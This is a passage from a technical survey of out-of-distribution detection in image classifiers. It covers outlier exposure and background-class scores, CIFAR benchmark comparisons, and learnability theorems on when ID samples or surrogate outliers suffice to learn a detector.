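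$$(1-m)+d\,L>c.$$

When misclassification costs nothing, the first term disappears and only the likelihood ratio counts.

The scores above fit this rule. With $\lambda=1$, rearranging $s_2<t$ gives $(1-m)+tL>1-t$, so thresholding $s_2$ at $t$ is optimal for this combined job if $c=1-t$ and $d=t$. For $s_3$ the same rearrangement gives $c=1-t$ and $d=t-1/K$, so OE's score suits someone who minds accepted outliers slightly less. The bias these scores show on a pure detection benchmark may be what a user wants from a deployed classifier.

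### The 2022 comparison

To see how far these scores explain real detectors, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with OpenImages as the surrogate. They shrank its roughly nine million photographs to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. They used the same architecture for all objectives and the same training schedule for all except energy training, which fine-tuned an already trained classifier for ten epochs.

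The test outliers were house numbers, classrooms, two kinds of synthetic noise, web images from 80 Million Tiny Images and whichever CIFAR dataset was not the ID data. CIFAR-10 detectors were also tested on photographs of celebrities, which would not be outliers for CIFAR-100 because it has classes for men and women. The table gives the FPR95 in percent, both averaged over all test sets and for the other CIFAR dataset alone, which is the near-OOD case. "Shared" means that one network has separate outputs for a discriminator and a classifier.

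| Objective | Score | CIFAR-10: mean | CIFAR-10: near-OOD | CIFAR-100: mean | CIFAR-100: near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | $m$ | 53.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Energy | $s_1$ | 18.6 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 92.8 |
| Outlier exposure | $s_3$ | 15.2 | 54.1 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
| Background class | $s_1$ | 18.8 | 72.0 | 31.1 | 93.9 |
| Background class | $s_2$ | 16.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 | 84.5 |
| Background class | $s_3$ | 16.6 | 55.2 | 33.4 | 84.5 |
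| Shared | $s_1$ | 19.6 | 77.5 | 31.9 | 95.3 |
| Shared | $s_2$ | 16.0 | 58.8 | 33.0 | 82.7 |
| Shared | $s_3$ | 16.1 | 58.7 | 33.1 | 82.7 |

Every method that uses surrogates cuts the mean miss rate by about half or more. Among these methods, the choice of score matters more than the choice of objective, much as the theory suggests. Those that use $s_2$ or $s_3$ differ by at most about two points on both means, although their training losses look quite different. The two scores are nearly interchangeable here, except on the contrived coins.

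The means hide a large difference between near and far outliers. When CIFAR-10 detectors are tested on CIFAR-100 images, the background-class network misses 72% with $s_1$ and 55% with $s_2$. Both scores use the same trained weights, so the classifier term alone accounts for the gap. For CIFAR-100 detectors, $s_1$ has the best mean only because it does well on house numbers, missing about 11% where $s_2$ misses about 37%. On CIFAR-10 images, $s_1$ misses around 95%, as a random score would. Every outlier-trained detector for CIFAR-100 did worse on this near-OOD test than the plain classifier.

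As expected, the classifier term helped less when the surrogate was better. CIFAR was drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so outliers from that collection closely resemble CIFAR images. With these as surrogates, the CIFAR-10 background-class network missed 24.8% of CIFAR-100 images with $s_1$ and 24.1% with $s_2$, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 0.7. With house numbers as surrogates, which are a poor match for most test sets, $s_2$ and $s_3$ again mostly beat $s_1$.

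These are 2022 results from fairly small networks on tiny images, and the table shows single training runs. Repeating the training with five random seeds changed the mean FPR95 by a few tenths of a point in most cases, but by about two points for the CIFAR-100 background-class network with $s_2$. For CIFAR-10, the advantage of $s_2$ and $s_3$ over $s_1$ is much larger than this variation, but the differences among the methods that use $s_2$ or $s_3$ are not. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered OE's mean FPR95 from 52% to 35% for CIFAR-100 but hardly changed it for CIFAR-10.

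Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2018 that classifiers with a background (reject) class were less competitive than OE, even when trained on outliers. The later comparison suggests that the choice of score computed from such a network can matter as much as the extra class.

### What a shared network adds

In the shared network, the classification loss and the discriminator loss act on different outputs. Their population optimum is therefore the same as that of two separate networks, one for each task. In practice, sharing helped:

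| Mean FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, shared | CIFAR-100, separate | CIFAR-100, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator alone ($s_1$) | 23.5 | 19.6 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| Discriminator and classifier ($s_3$) | 21.4 | 16.1 | 41.9 | 33.1 |

Most of the gain in the combined score seems to come through the discriminator. When Bitterwolf and colleagues paired the shared discriminator with a separately trained classifier, the combined score did about as well as in the fully shared version, with 16.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.4% on CIFAR-100. Learning to classify the in-distribution images apparently gives a network features that also help it distinguish them from other images.

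The effect also runs the other way. On CIFAR-10, the shared classifier's maximum probability missed 29% of outliers, compared with 53% for the plain classifier, even though no loss term penalised it for confident predictions on outliers.

A separate discriminator output can also learn from ID images without class labels. When only one in ten CIFAR-10 training images had a label, standard OE used only the labelled ones and missed 86% of outliers on average, while the shared discriminator used all the images and missed 28%.

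### Do uniform labels "over-soften" predictions?

A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but OE's uniform labels train the network to give both classes the same probability. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "over-softening" and argues that it makes detection worse. Its alternative, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), flattens the network's own prediction for the outlier by dividing the logits by a learned temperature $T>1$, then uses the result as the label. The label for a school bus then still leans towards "truck".

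OE's population optimum already preserves some of this lean. Suppose a school bus has $i=0.2$ and, if it were ID, a 95% probability of being a truck. With ten classes, the optimal OE output for "truck" is $0.2\times0.95+0.8/10=0.27$, compared with about 0.08 for each other class. The optimal output is exactly uniform only if $i=0$ or the ID classes are equally likely for that input.

Softened labels also eventually lead to uniform predictions on inputs with $i=0$, which are pure outliers. With a fixed $T$ above 1, only the uniform prediction equals its own softened version, so the network's predictions keep flattening as it trains towards softened versions of them. Any benefit from softening would have to come from inputs where ID data and outliers overlap, or from the more gradual change in predictions during training.

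The theoretical case rests mainly on a theorem about a margin $\Delta$, defined as the average maximum softmax probability on ID data minus the average on outliers. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the average gaps between the top two logits on ID data and on outliers, and let $v^2$ be the variance of the gap on outliers. With

$$g(u)=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-u}},$$

the theorem states that

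$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}}-g(\mu_{\text{out}})-\tfrac12\,g'(\mu_{\text{out}})\,v^2+R,$$

where $R$ collects the remaining terms. Wan and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which shrinking the outlier gaps helps at first but hurts if it goes too far.

An upper bound on the margin can show that a method must fail to reach a given margin. If the bound were 0.1, for example, no network with those statistics could have a margin of 0.2. But an upper bound cannot show that one method beats another, because a network with a high bound may still have a small margin. Showing that AOE beats OE would require a lower bound for AOE that exceeds the upper bound for OE, which the theorem does not provide.

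Taken at face value, and leaving $R$ aside, the bound is highest when predictions on outliers are uniform. Every outlier gap is then zero, so $\mu_{\text{out}}=0$, where $g$ is smallest. The variance term, which can only lower the bound, is also zero. This term does not penalise strong flattening, because its coefficient shrinks as $\mu_{\text{out}}$ falls from $\log(K-1)$ to zero. With ten classes, $g'$ drops from 0.25 to 0.09 over this range.

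The remainder $R$ is also a problem because the theorem doesn't bound its size. One step of the proof needs a lower bound on the average outlier score but replaces $g''$ with the larger quantity $g'$, which moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The proof then includes the discrepancy in $R$.

A larger margin between mean scores does not always mean better detection. If every ID input scores 0.5 and every outlier scores 0.4, the margin is 0.1 and the AUROC is 1. If instead 80% of ID inputs score 1, the other 20% score 0.1 and every outlier scores 0.2, the margin rises to 0.62 but the AUROC falls to 0.8.

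One gradient step towards a uniform label does shrink the differences between logits, and a step towards a softened label shrinks them less. These two results support the argument, but they don't imply that less shrinking improves detection, which the argument also needs.

The experiments are a separate matter, since a method can work for reasons its theory misses. Wan and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and averaged over several runs. The FPR95 figures below, in percent, are for the version that learns the temperature and the network together:

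| ID data | Near-OOD: OE | Near-OOD: AOE | Far-OOD: OE | Far-OOD: AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

AOE does better in every column, usually by about two points. The gains in the paper's abstract are slightly larger in two cases because they use the better of two versions of AOE for each comparison. The only large improvement, on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, comes mostly from images of house numbers, where the miss rate fell from 52% to 25%. On the other three far-OOD test sets, it fell by about 1.5 to 4 points.

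Two control experiments make it doubtful that class relations explain AOE's gains. Replacing uniform labels with random soft labels, which contain no information about what an outlier resembles, cut the far-OOD miss rate for CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 50.2%. This was about half of AOE's gain, although the runs varied a lot. Using a WideResNet instead of a ResNet-18 helped far more than changing the labels: plain OE reached 36.3%, and AOE improved this only to 35.0%. AOE looks like a modest practical improvement, but the over-softening theory behind it remains unproven.

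The same experiments also compare OE with OCL, which uses an extra outlier class, and as in 2022, neither approach did better in every case. OE had lower miss rates on CIFAR-10 for both near and far outliers, while OCL had lower miss rates on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

### One optimum, different detectors

All the derivations above assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to the optimum "can be infinitely slow", and in some of their experiments, methods that share an optimum performed very differently. In theory, a density model and a discriminator trained against uniform noise should rank all inputs identically. But with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, two density models had AUROCs of 0.07 and 0.21, while the discriminator had 0.71. With photographs of classrooms as outliers, the order reversed, and the AUROCs were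 0.89, 0.83 and 0.35 respectively.

Realistic surrogates reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained detectors for photographs of apple leaves, using the same 1,600 surrogate images each time. On photographs of flowers, an explicit outlier class reached an AUROC of 0.999 and energy training reached 0.952, although both objectives are meant to estimate $s_1$. OE reached 0.826. The network with the outlier class was initialized with general-purpose ImageNet weights, while the other two were initialized from a finished leaf classifier. This may explain part of the difference, but an objective's population optimum doesn't depend on initialization.

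A network can also come close to the optimum on its training distributions by relying on a superficial cue that does not help it detect other outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that when the surrogates had been resized by a different method from the ID images, the discriminator learned to detect the resizing. It classified the training data perfectly but did not generalise to the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues encountered a similar problem with text and had to preprocess the surrogates to look more like the ID data so that the network could not rely on such cues. Because these cues separate the ID data from the surrogates used in training, a network can reach a low training loss without learning any other difference.

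## What outlier samples make learnable

The optimum of a training objective describes a learner with unlimited data. A learner with a finite sample can fail whatever objective it uses, because too many outlier distributions are consistent with that sample. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when this happens to learners that have only ID samples. Outlier samples remove most of the obstacles they found, but only if the samples come from the right distribution.

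### Learning from ID samples alone

Suppose a learner receives $n$ ID samples and returns a detector $h_n$ from some class $\mathcal H$. Write $F(h)$ for a detector's false-alarm rate and $M(h)$ for its miss rate. If a share $\pi$ of test inputs are outliers, the detector's risk is

$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,F(h) + \pi\,M(h).$$

In this notation, OOD detection is learnable in a domain space if some learner satisfies

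$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_\pi(h_n) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R_\pi(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n \to 0,$$

for every pair of distributions in the space and every $\pi$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The learner knows the domain space but not the pair or $\pi$, and no amount of ID data gives any information about $\pi$. (The full definition also counts ID inputs that the classifier puts in the wrong class.)

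### Overlap and the unknown share of outliers

For a given pair of distributions, the learner's average false-alarm and miss rates do not depend on $\pi$, so its average risk is a straight line in $\pi$. If the learner succeeds, this line approaches the lowest achievable risk at every $\pi$, which must then be a straight line too:

$$\inf_{h} R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_{h} F(h) + \pi \inf_{h} M(h).$$

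Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. Most classes contain one detector that accepts everything and another that flags everything, so the right-hand side is zero. But if the two distributions overlap, even the best detector makes some mistakes, so the left-hand side is positive for any $\pi$ strictly between 0 and 1, and the condition fails. No learner can then succeed over the space of all pairs, unless the detectors in its class all agree on every input.

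For example, let ID inputs be uniform between 0 and 2 and outliers uniform between 1 and 3. If 10% of inputs are outliers, the best detector accepts everything in the overlap. If 90% are outliers, the best detector flags everything in the overlap. Each has a risk of 0.05. A detector that flags a fraction $f$ of the overlap has a risk of $0.05+0.4f$ in the first case and $0.45-0.4f$ in the second. These risks add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is at least 0.25, which is five times the optimum.

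Outlier samples would not help with this. The argument holds even for a domain space with a single pair, where the learner can know both distributions exactly but would still have to guess $\pi$. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection becomes learnable in some spaces with overlapping distributions if $\pi$ is known in advance. The Neyman–Pearson approach avoids the problem by limiting the false-alarm rate instead of minimising a total that depends on $\pi$.

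In their 2024 extension, Fang and colleagues show that the impossibility result also applies to AUROC, though for a different reason, since AUROC does not depend on $\pi$. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, A and B, and half of the ID data are A. The outliers are either all A or all B. Ranking A lower gives an AUROC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, and ranking B lower does the reverse. The ID data are the same in both cases, so no learner can approach 0.75 in both from ID data alone. Here outliers do help, since a single one reveals which case it is.

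### Disjoint distributions and limited classes

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Their "separate space" contains every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution distributions whose supports are disjoint. Detection is not learnable there if the detector class has finite VC dimension, every input is flagged by at least one detector in the class, and there is no limit to how many inputs its detectors can accept.

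The linear condition also applies to several outlier distributions at once. If some detector in the class accepts all of $m$ inputs, we can put the ID data on any non-empty subset of them and treat each remaining input as its own outlier distribution. The detector that accepts all $m$ inputs has no false alarms, and each outlier has some detector that flags it. If detection were learnable, the lowest risk on any mixture of these distributions would therefore have to be zero, so a single detector in the class would have to accept the chosen subset and flag the rest. A class with finite VC dimension cannot do this for every non-empty subset when $m$ is arbitrarily large, so detection is not learnable.

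Neural networks of a fixed size normally have finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that some architecture makes detection learnable in the separate space if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it doesn't help much because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32 × 32 colour images, each with 3,072 values at 256 levels.

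Garov and Chaudhuri prove a "no free lunch" theorem showing that a finite input space helps little. If there are $3N$ possible inputs and a learner sees $N$ ID samples, its expected risk is at least $\min\{\pi, (1-\pi)/2\}$ for some pair of ID and outlier distributions with disjoint supports. This bound is 0.25 when half the test inputs are outliers. A learner would need a number of samples comparable to the number of possible images, and would then be memorising them.

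### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

One response is that the definition is too strict, because it requires the same sample size to suffice for every pair in the domain space. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the learner decides when to stop sampling. It must eventually stop, and its detector must then be within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$, but no single limit on the sample size has to hold for all pairs. They also let the learner know $\pi$ and choose any detector, so a limited class of detectors can't be the reason it fails.

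Disjoint supports are still not enough. Suppose ID data is uniform between 0 and 1. In a second case, a tiny gap of width $w$ around some point $y$ has its probability moved to the point 3, and every outlier equals $y$. With $k$ ID samples, the learner sees no sign of the gap with probability at least $1-kw$. So if it tends to accept $y$ when there is no gap, it also tends to accept $y$ when there is one, and so misses every outlier.

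To keep its risk at or below $\lambda$ for all such pairs, the learner can accept any given $y$ with probability at most about $\lambda/\pi$. But $y$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1. When there is no gap, the learner therefore flags at least a share $1-\lambda/\pi$ of ID inputs on average, which gives

$$\lambda \ge (1-\pi)\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\pi}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda \ge \pi(1-\pi).$$

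With $\pi=0.5$, the expected risk is at least 0.25 for some pair, no matter how many ID samples the learner draws. A single outlier would solve the problem completely, because every outlier equals $y$ and no ID point does.

Stronger assumptions give better results. The table summarises what Garov and Chaudhuri prove for inputs that are vectors of real numbers:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
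|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a Hölder-continuous ID or outlier density | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, with an ID distribution that has a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum diameter |

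A "no" means that learning fails over the space of all pairs that satisfy the assumption. A smaller space may still be learnable.

The distance assumption formalizes far-OOD detection. The learner accepts every point within $\tau$ of an ID sample and flags the rest. It never misses an outlier, and its false-alarm rate falls as the samples fill the ID support. The learner can stop once its false-alarm rate on fresh ID samples is low enough.

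For a uniform guarantee, the learner can divide the region that may contain ID data into cubes of diameter $\tau$ and accept every cube that contains a sample. If the ID support has a diameter of at most 1 and $\tau=0.1$, the proof uses about 800 cubes in two dimensions, and about 155,000 samples guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% probability. In ten dimensions, the proof uses about $10^{18}$ cubes. This guarantee would need far more structure than a gap between the supports to work for photographs.

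Hölder continuity limits how quickly a density can change by requiring $|p(x)-p(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$ for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. If the outlier density is Hölder continuous and the supports are disjoint, the outlier density is zero at every ID point and at most $Cr^{\gamma}$ within a distance $r$ of one. Outliers can then come arbitrarily close to ID data, but few do, so the learner can safely accept small regions around its samples. If instead the ID density is Hölder continuous, ID data must be rare near outliers, and the learner accepts only regions that contain enough samples. These results cover some near-OOD problems, which still lack a general theory.

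When the ID support is convex, the natural detector accepts the convex hull of the ID samples, the smallest convex region containing them. The hull lies inside the ID support, so it contains no outliers. On a line, this detector works uniformly over ID distributions. In two dimensions, it fails if nearly all ID data lie exactly on a circle and a few lie inside, because the hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules out this case, but the data can still concentrate in a thin ring at the edge of the disc, and the learner needs more samples as the ring gets thinner.

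### A disproved conjecture

In 2022, Fang and colleagues conjectured that if a class of detectors is learnable in the ordinary two-class sense (which for yes/no rules means that its VC dimension is finite), then OOD detection is learnable with that class exactly when a "compatibility condition" holds. The condition is that, for each ID distribution and any tolerance above zero, the class contains one detector that comes within that tolerance of both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, for all the outlier distributions that may accompany that ID distribution.

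The example with the tiny gap disproves this. Garov and Chaudhuri use a class in which each detector flags a single point of the interval, which has VC dimension 1. They check the condition separately for each pair of ID and outlier distributions, whereas the original version requires one detector to work for all outlier distributions that share an ID distribution. A slightly larger class, in which each detector flags one interval and accepts everything else, meets the original condition too. The detector that flags the gap is perfect for every outlier inside it, and the class has VC dimension 2. So a very simple class can contain a perfect detector, but a learner cannot tell from ID samples which one it is.

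### Adding samples of the test outliers

Suppose the learner has $m$ ID samples and $n$ samples from the test outlier distribution. Separating them is ordinary two-class classification, and standard theory gives a guarantee for each error rate.

Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class, and let $\hat F(h)$ and $\hat M(h)$ be the error rates on the training samples. For some universal constant $c$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every detector in the class satisfies

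$$|F(h)-\hat F(h)| \le e_m \quad\text{and}\quad |M(h)-\hat M(h)| \le e_n, \qquad e_k = c\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(2/\delta)}{k}}.$$

Let $h^*$ be the detector with the lowest miss rate among those in the class whose false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. The learner does not know $h^*$, so it picks the detector $\hat h$ with the lowest $\hat M$ among those with $\hat F \le \alpha + e_m$. Since $h^*$ also meets this limit, $\hat M(\hat h) \le \hat M(h^*)$. Therefore

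$$F(\hat h) \le \hat F(\hat h)+e_m \le \alpha + 2e_m,$$

$$M(\hat h) \le \hat M(\hat h)+e_n \le \hat M(h^*)+e_n \le M(h^*)+2e_n.$$

Both rates are within $\varepsilon$ of their targets once $m$ and $n$ are each at least

$$\frac{4c^2\,\big(d+\log(2/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This holds for every pair of distributions, with or without overlap, and does not depend on the number of possible inputs or on $\pi$. The learner does not need $\pi$ because it has a limit on false alarms and does not have to balance the two kinds of error. The two samples serve different purposes, so a million ID images do not make up for having only ten outliers.

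Mehendale, Challa and colleagues (2025), in *Radon-Nikodým Derivative*, prove a result of this kind for labelled anomalies. The training and test anomalies come from the same distribution, and only their share changes, to one half in testing. The Radon–Nikodym derivative is the weight that converts the training mixture into the test mixture. If 1% of training examples are anomalies, the weight is 50 for an anomaly and about 0.5 for a normal example. They show that detection is learnable if the class of detectors is learnable in the ordinary sense, the weight is bounded above and below, and the class contains a perfect detector. The separate bounds on $F$ and $M$ lead to the same conclusion without requiring a perfect detector. Neither argument covers surrogates drawn from a different distribution than the test anomalies.

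A PAC analysis of transformers, the networks behind most language models, proves even less about training with outliers. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*, show that detection with disjoint supports is learnable for transformers if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, but the theorem assumes that training includes no real outliers. They recommend auxiliary outliers because the usual classification loss does not penalise a model for confusing outliers with ID data. In their experiments on simple artificial data, performance improved as synthetic outliers became more varied, which supports the recommendation but does not prove it.

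### Ten thousand cells

A small example shows how much outlier samples can contribute when nothing else links one input to another. A random half of 10,000 cells holds ID data and the other half holds outliers, each spread uniformly over its cells. The learner knows this setup, but not which cells hold which type of data.

With 1,000 ID samples and no outliers, the learner sees about 906 different ID cells, since some samples land in the same cell. It can safely accept these. All the unseen cells look alike, so its only real choice is what fraction $f$ of them to flag. If it has seen $s$ ID cells, its expected error rates are

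$$F = f\Big(1-\frac{s}{5000}\Big), \qquad M = 1-f, \qquad F+M = 1-\frac{fs}{5000}.$$

The sum is lowest at $f=1$, when the learner flags every unseen cell. Its average is then $(1-1/5000)^{1000} \approx 0.82$, and no method can achieve a lower average. Flagging inputs by coin toss gives a sum of 1.

With 25,000 samples of the true outliers, the learner can flag every cell that contains one. It raises no false alarms, because ID data never fall in those cells. It misses only the outliers in cells that contain no sample, a share of $(1-1/5000)^{25000} \approx 0.7\%$.

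Part of this improvement comes from having more data. In this symmetrical setup, an outlier helps no more than another ID sample. A learner with 25,000 ID samples could accept only the cells it has seen, which would give no misses and about 0.7% false alarms. Adding just 1,000 true outliers to the original 1,000 ID samples would leave the lowest possible sum at 0.82.

Outliers help far more when they occupy a smaller region than the ID data. Suppose only 5,000 of ten million cells hold outliers. With 25,000 ID samples alone, the lowest possible sum is about 0.998, hardly better than tossing a coin. With 25,000 true outliers, the learner again misses only 0.7% of outliers and raises no false alarms. The gap example is an extreme case, with all the outliers at one point.

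### Surrogates that land elsewhere

In the earlier example with 10,000 cells and 1,000 ID samples, suppose the learner also gets a million surrogates that all land outside these cells. If where they land is unrelated to which cells hold outliers, the surrogates add no information about the cells, and the lower bound stays at 0.82. A learner that flags only the places where surrogates fell would do worse, since it would miss every test outlier despite making no errors in training.

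If the surrogates hit a random 2,500 of the 5,000 outlier cells, the learner can flag those and accept everything else. It then has no false alarms and a miss rate of 50%, so the sum of the two rates falls to 0.5. Only coverage of the support matters here, because ID data and outliers never share a cell. The likelihood ratio is therefore infinite in every outlier cell, and the learner doesn't need to rank these cells. Surrogates can be much more common in some cells than in others, as long as there are enough of them to reach the cells where they are rare.

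In the two-class guarantee, the bound on $F$ uses only ID samples, so the false-alarm rate stays close to its limit even if the surrogates are useless. The bound on $M$ covers only surrogates. Extending it to test outliers requires a connection between surrogates and test outliers, which the transfer exponent is one way to express.

### Assumptions that can replace outlier samples

The cells are hard to learn because a label on one gives no information about its neighbours. Suppose instead that they lie in a row, and the learner knows that ID data fill everything to the left of some unknown cut-off and outliers fill everything to the right. The learner can then flag anything to the right of its rightmost ID sample. With 1,000 ID samples and no outlier samples, this rule misses no outliers and has an average false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

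A known gap, a known limit on how fast a density changes, or a convex ID support with a density can serve the same purpose in more than one dimension. How plausible these assumptions are depends on the data. A gap is reasonable between photographs of trucks and house numbers, but much less so between trucks and pickup trucks. Convexity is a poor assumption for raw pixels, since the average of two photographs is usually a blurry double exposure. ID samples alone cannot confirm a gap, because it also depends on where the outliers lie, but a single real outlier within $\tau$ of an ID sample is enough to refute it.

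Fang and colleagues give two other substitutes. One is a finite list of possible ID distributions. On a bounded input space, detection is learnable exactly when the compatibility condition holds, because the learner only has to work out which distribution on the list produced its samples. The theorem assumes that the learner knows every distribution on the list exactly, which is a strong assumption for images. They argue that a finite list suits practice because researchers have a finite number of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but each dataset is only a sample from a distribution.

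The other substitute is a known background measure $\mu$ with finite total mass, such as ordinary volume in a bounded region. For some fixed $b$, an equal mixture of ID data and outliers must have a density with respect to $\mu$ that is between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere. If the class also has finite VC dimension and contains a perfect detector, detection is learnable from ID samples alone.

The background does the work of outlier samples. Wherever ID data are absent, outliers must be present, so the learner should accept as little of the background as it can while still accepting all its ID samples. Call the true ID region $S$ and the accepted region $A$. The ID density in $S$ is at least $2/b$, so the part of $S$ outside $A$ has a background measure of at most $(b/2)F$. A perfect detector accepts $S$, so the learner's choice of $A$ is no larger than $S$. The part of $A$ outside $S$ therefore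 also measures at most $(b/2)F$. Since the outlier density is at most $2b$,

$$M \le 2b\cdot\frac{b}{2}\,F = b^2F.$$

With $b=2$, a false-alarm rate of 1% guarantees a miss rate of at most 4%. But if the background is uniform over all possible images and ID photographs fill a billionth of that space, their average density is $10^9$. Then $b$ is at least $5\times10^8$, and the bound rules out a 100% miss rate only if the false-alarm rate is below about $4\times10^{-18}$.

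## When a different surrogate still yields the right detector

Kalan and Kpotufe work out when training on surrogate outliers would yield the best detector for the test outliers if data were unlimited. They then ask how many surrogates it takes to get close to that detector.

### When the best detectors coincide

For any number $\lambda$, the inputs with a likelihood ratio of at least $\lambda$ form a level set. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector at a given false-alarm limit flags a level set. So if every level set for the surrogates is also a level set for the test outliers, a detector that is best for the surrogates at any false-alarm limit is also best for the test outliers at that limit. Kalan and Kpotufe's proof assumes that ID data, surrogates and test outliers all have the same support, and that the false-alarm rate of a level set is continuous in $\lambda$ and strictly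 decreases as $\lambda$ increases.

The ratios can be very different. In the earlier Gaussian example, with ID inputs around 0, surrogates around 10 and test outliers around 3, an input at 2 has a likelihood ratio of about $10^{-13}$ for the surrogates and 4.5 for the test outliers. But both ratios rise with $x$, so in both cases the best detector with at most 5% false alarms flags inputs above 1.645. This detector misses 8.8% of outliers around 3, the lowest rate possible within that limit. If the test outliers lie around −3 instead, it catches only about two in a million.

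The false-alarm limit makes the distant surrogates useful. Without it, a classifier trained to make the fewest errors on equal numbers of ID inputs and surrogates would put its boundary halfway between them, at 5, and miss 98% of outliers around 3.

Scott (2019) had already proved a result of this kind in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*. The learner has labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. Scott assumes that an input's probability of being an outlier in the training data is a strictly increasing function of its probability of being an outlier in the test data. The learner doesn't need to know the function, because any strictly increasing function preserves the ranking of inputs.

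Scott sets the threshold by limiting the share of all test inputs that the detector flags, which the learner can measure without labels. This suits a team that has time to check only 5% of what comes in. In the example, if 10% of test inputs are outliers around 3, a 5% limit puts the threshold at about 3.03 and catches about half of them. As the samples grow, the learned detector converges to the best one even if training and test data differ greatly, as long as test inputs fall only where training inputs can. Scott also gives a rate of convergence, but it assumes an estimate of the training probability that is accurate everywhere, which is hard to get where surrogates are rare.

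A shared ranking is more than a user with one fixed false-alarm limit needs. Take the earlier four kinds of input, with the same surrogates but different test outliers:

| Kind | Share of ID inputs | Share of surrogates | Share of test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 32% |
| C | 4% | 32% | 60% |
| D | 1% | 3% | 3% |

B is the most suspicious kind when judged by the surrogates, and C is when judged by the test outliers. With a limit of 9%, this makes no difference, because the best detector flags both kinds in either case. With a limit of 5%, the best detector for the surrogates flags B, which catches 32% of the test outliers. Flagging C and D instead uses as much of the limit and catches 63%.

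A small disagreement between level sets does not always matter either. Kalan and Kpotufe point out that surrogates and test outliers with the same mean can have different best detectors if their variances differ. Suppose the surrogates have standard deviation 1 and the test outliers 0.5. If both have mean 3, the best detector for the test outliers flags inputs between about 1.645 and 6.355. The surrogates' detector flags everything above 1.645 and does practically as well. If both have mean 1, the best detector for the test outliers flags inputs between roughly 1.18 and 1.49 and catches 19% of them, while the surrogates' detector catches only 10%.

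### The price of breadth

A learner who doesn't know which side the test outliers will come from can use surrogates on both sides. If half of them lie around 10 and half around −10, training produces the earlier two-sided detector. It flags every input more than 1.96 from zero and misses about 15% of outliers around either 3 or −3.

Compared with the one-sided detector, using the broader surrogates raises the miss rate by six percentage points if the outliers lie around 3 and lowers it by 85 points if they lie around −3. The broader surrogates therefore give a lower average miss rate when at least about 7% of the test outliers are on the negative side.

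The two sides need not have equal numbers of surrogates, especially if the surrogates are far away. With 90% of them around 10 and 10% around −10, the cut-offs are 1.86 and −2.08, and the detector misses 13% of outliers around 3 and 18% around −3. With the same split around 3 and −3, the cut-offs are 1.72 and −2.45, and the detector misses 10% and 29%. A ninefold difference in numbers hardly moves the cut-offs for distant surrogates because their likelihood ratio changes so steeply.

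Spreading surrogates over all directions raises the miss rate more as the number of dimensions grows. Let ID inputs be standard normal in $k$ dimensions, with outliers centred 3 units from the ID centre in some direction. Surrogates from that direction still give a miss rate of 8.8%, whatever $k$ is. Surrogates spread evenly over all directions give a detector that flags inputs far from the centre, and it misses 15% of outliers in one dimension, about half in ten dimensions and about 84% in a hundred. Images have thousands of dimensions, but realistic outliers may differ from ID data in far fewer directions.

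### Where no surrogate falls

To handle surrogates that leave some regions empty, Kalan and Kpotufe consider only detectors that flag everything outside the ID support, where they treat the likelihood ratio as infinite. Under this restriction, they prove that for any false-alarm limit $\alpha$ that level sets can meet exactly, the surrogates lead to the right detector if and only if the surrogate level set with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is also a level set for the test outliers, ignoring sets of probability zero.

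With this restriction, the theorem assumes that the learner can tell where the ID support ends, which can be as hard to learn as the detector itself. A learner who knew this could flag exactly the inputs outside the support, catching every test outlier there without any surrogates. But the examples with tiny gaps in the ID data showed that ID samples alone do not generally reveal where the support ends.

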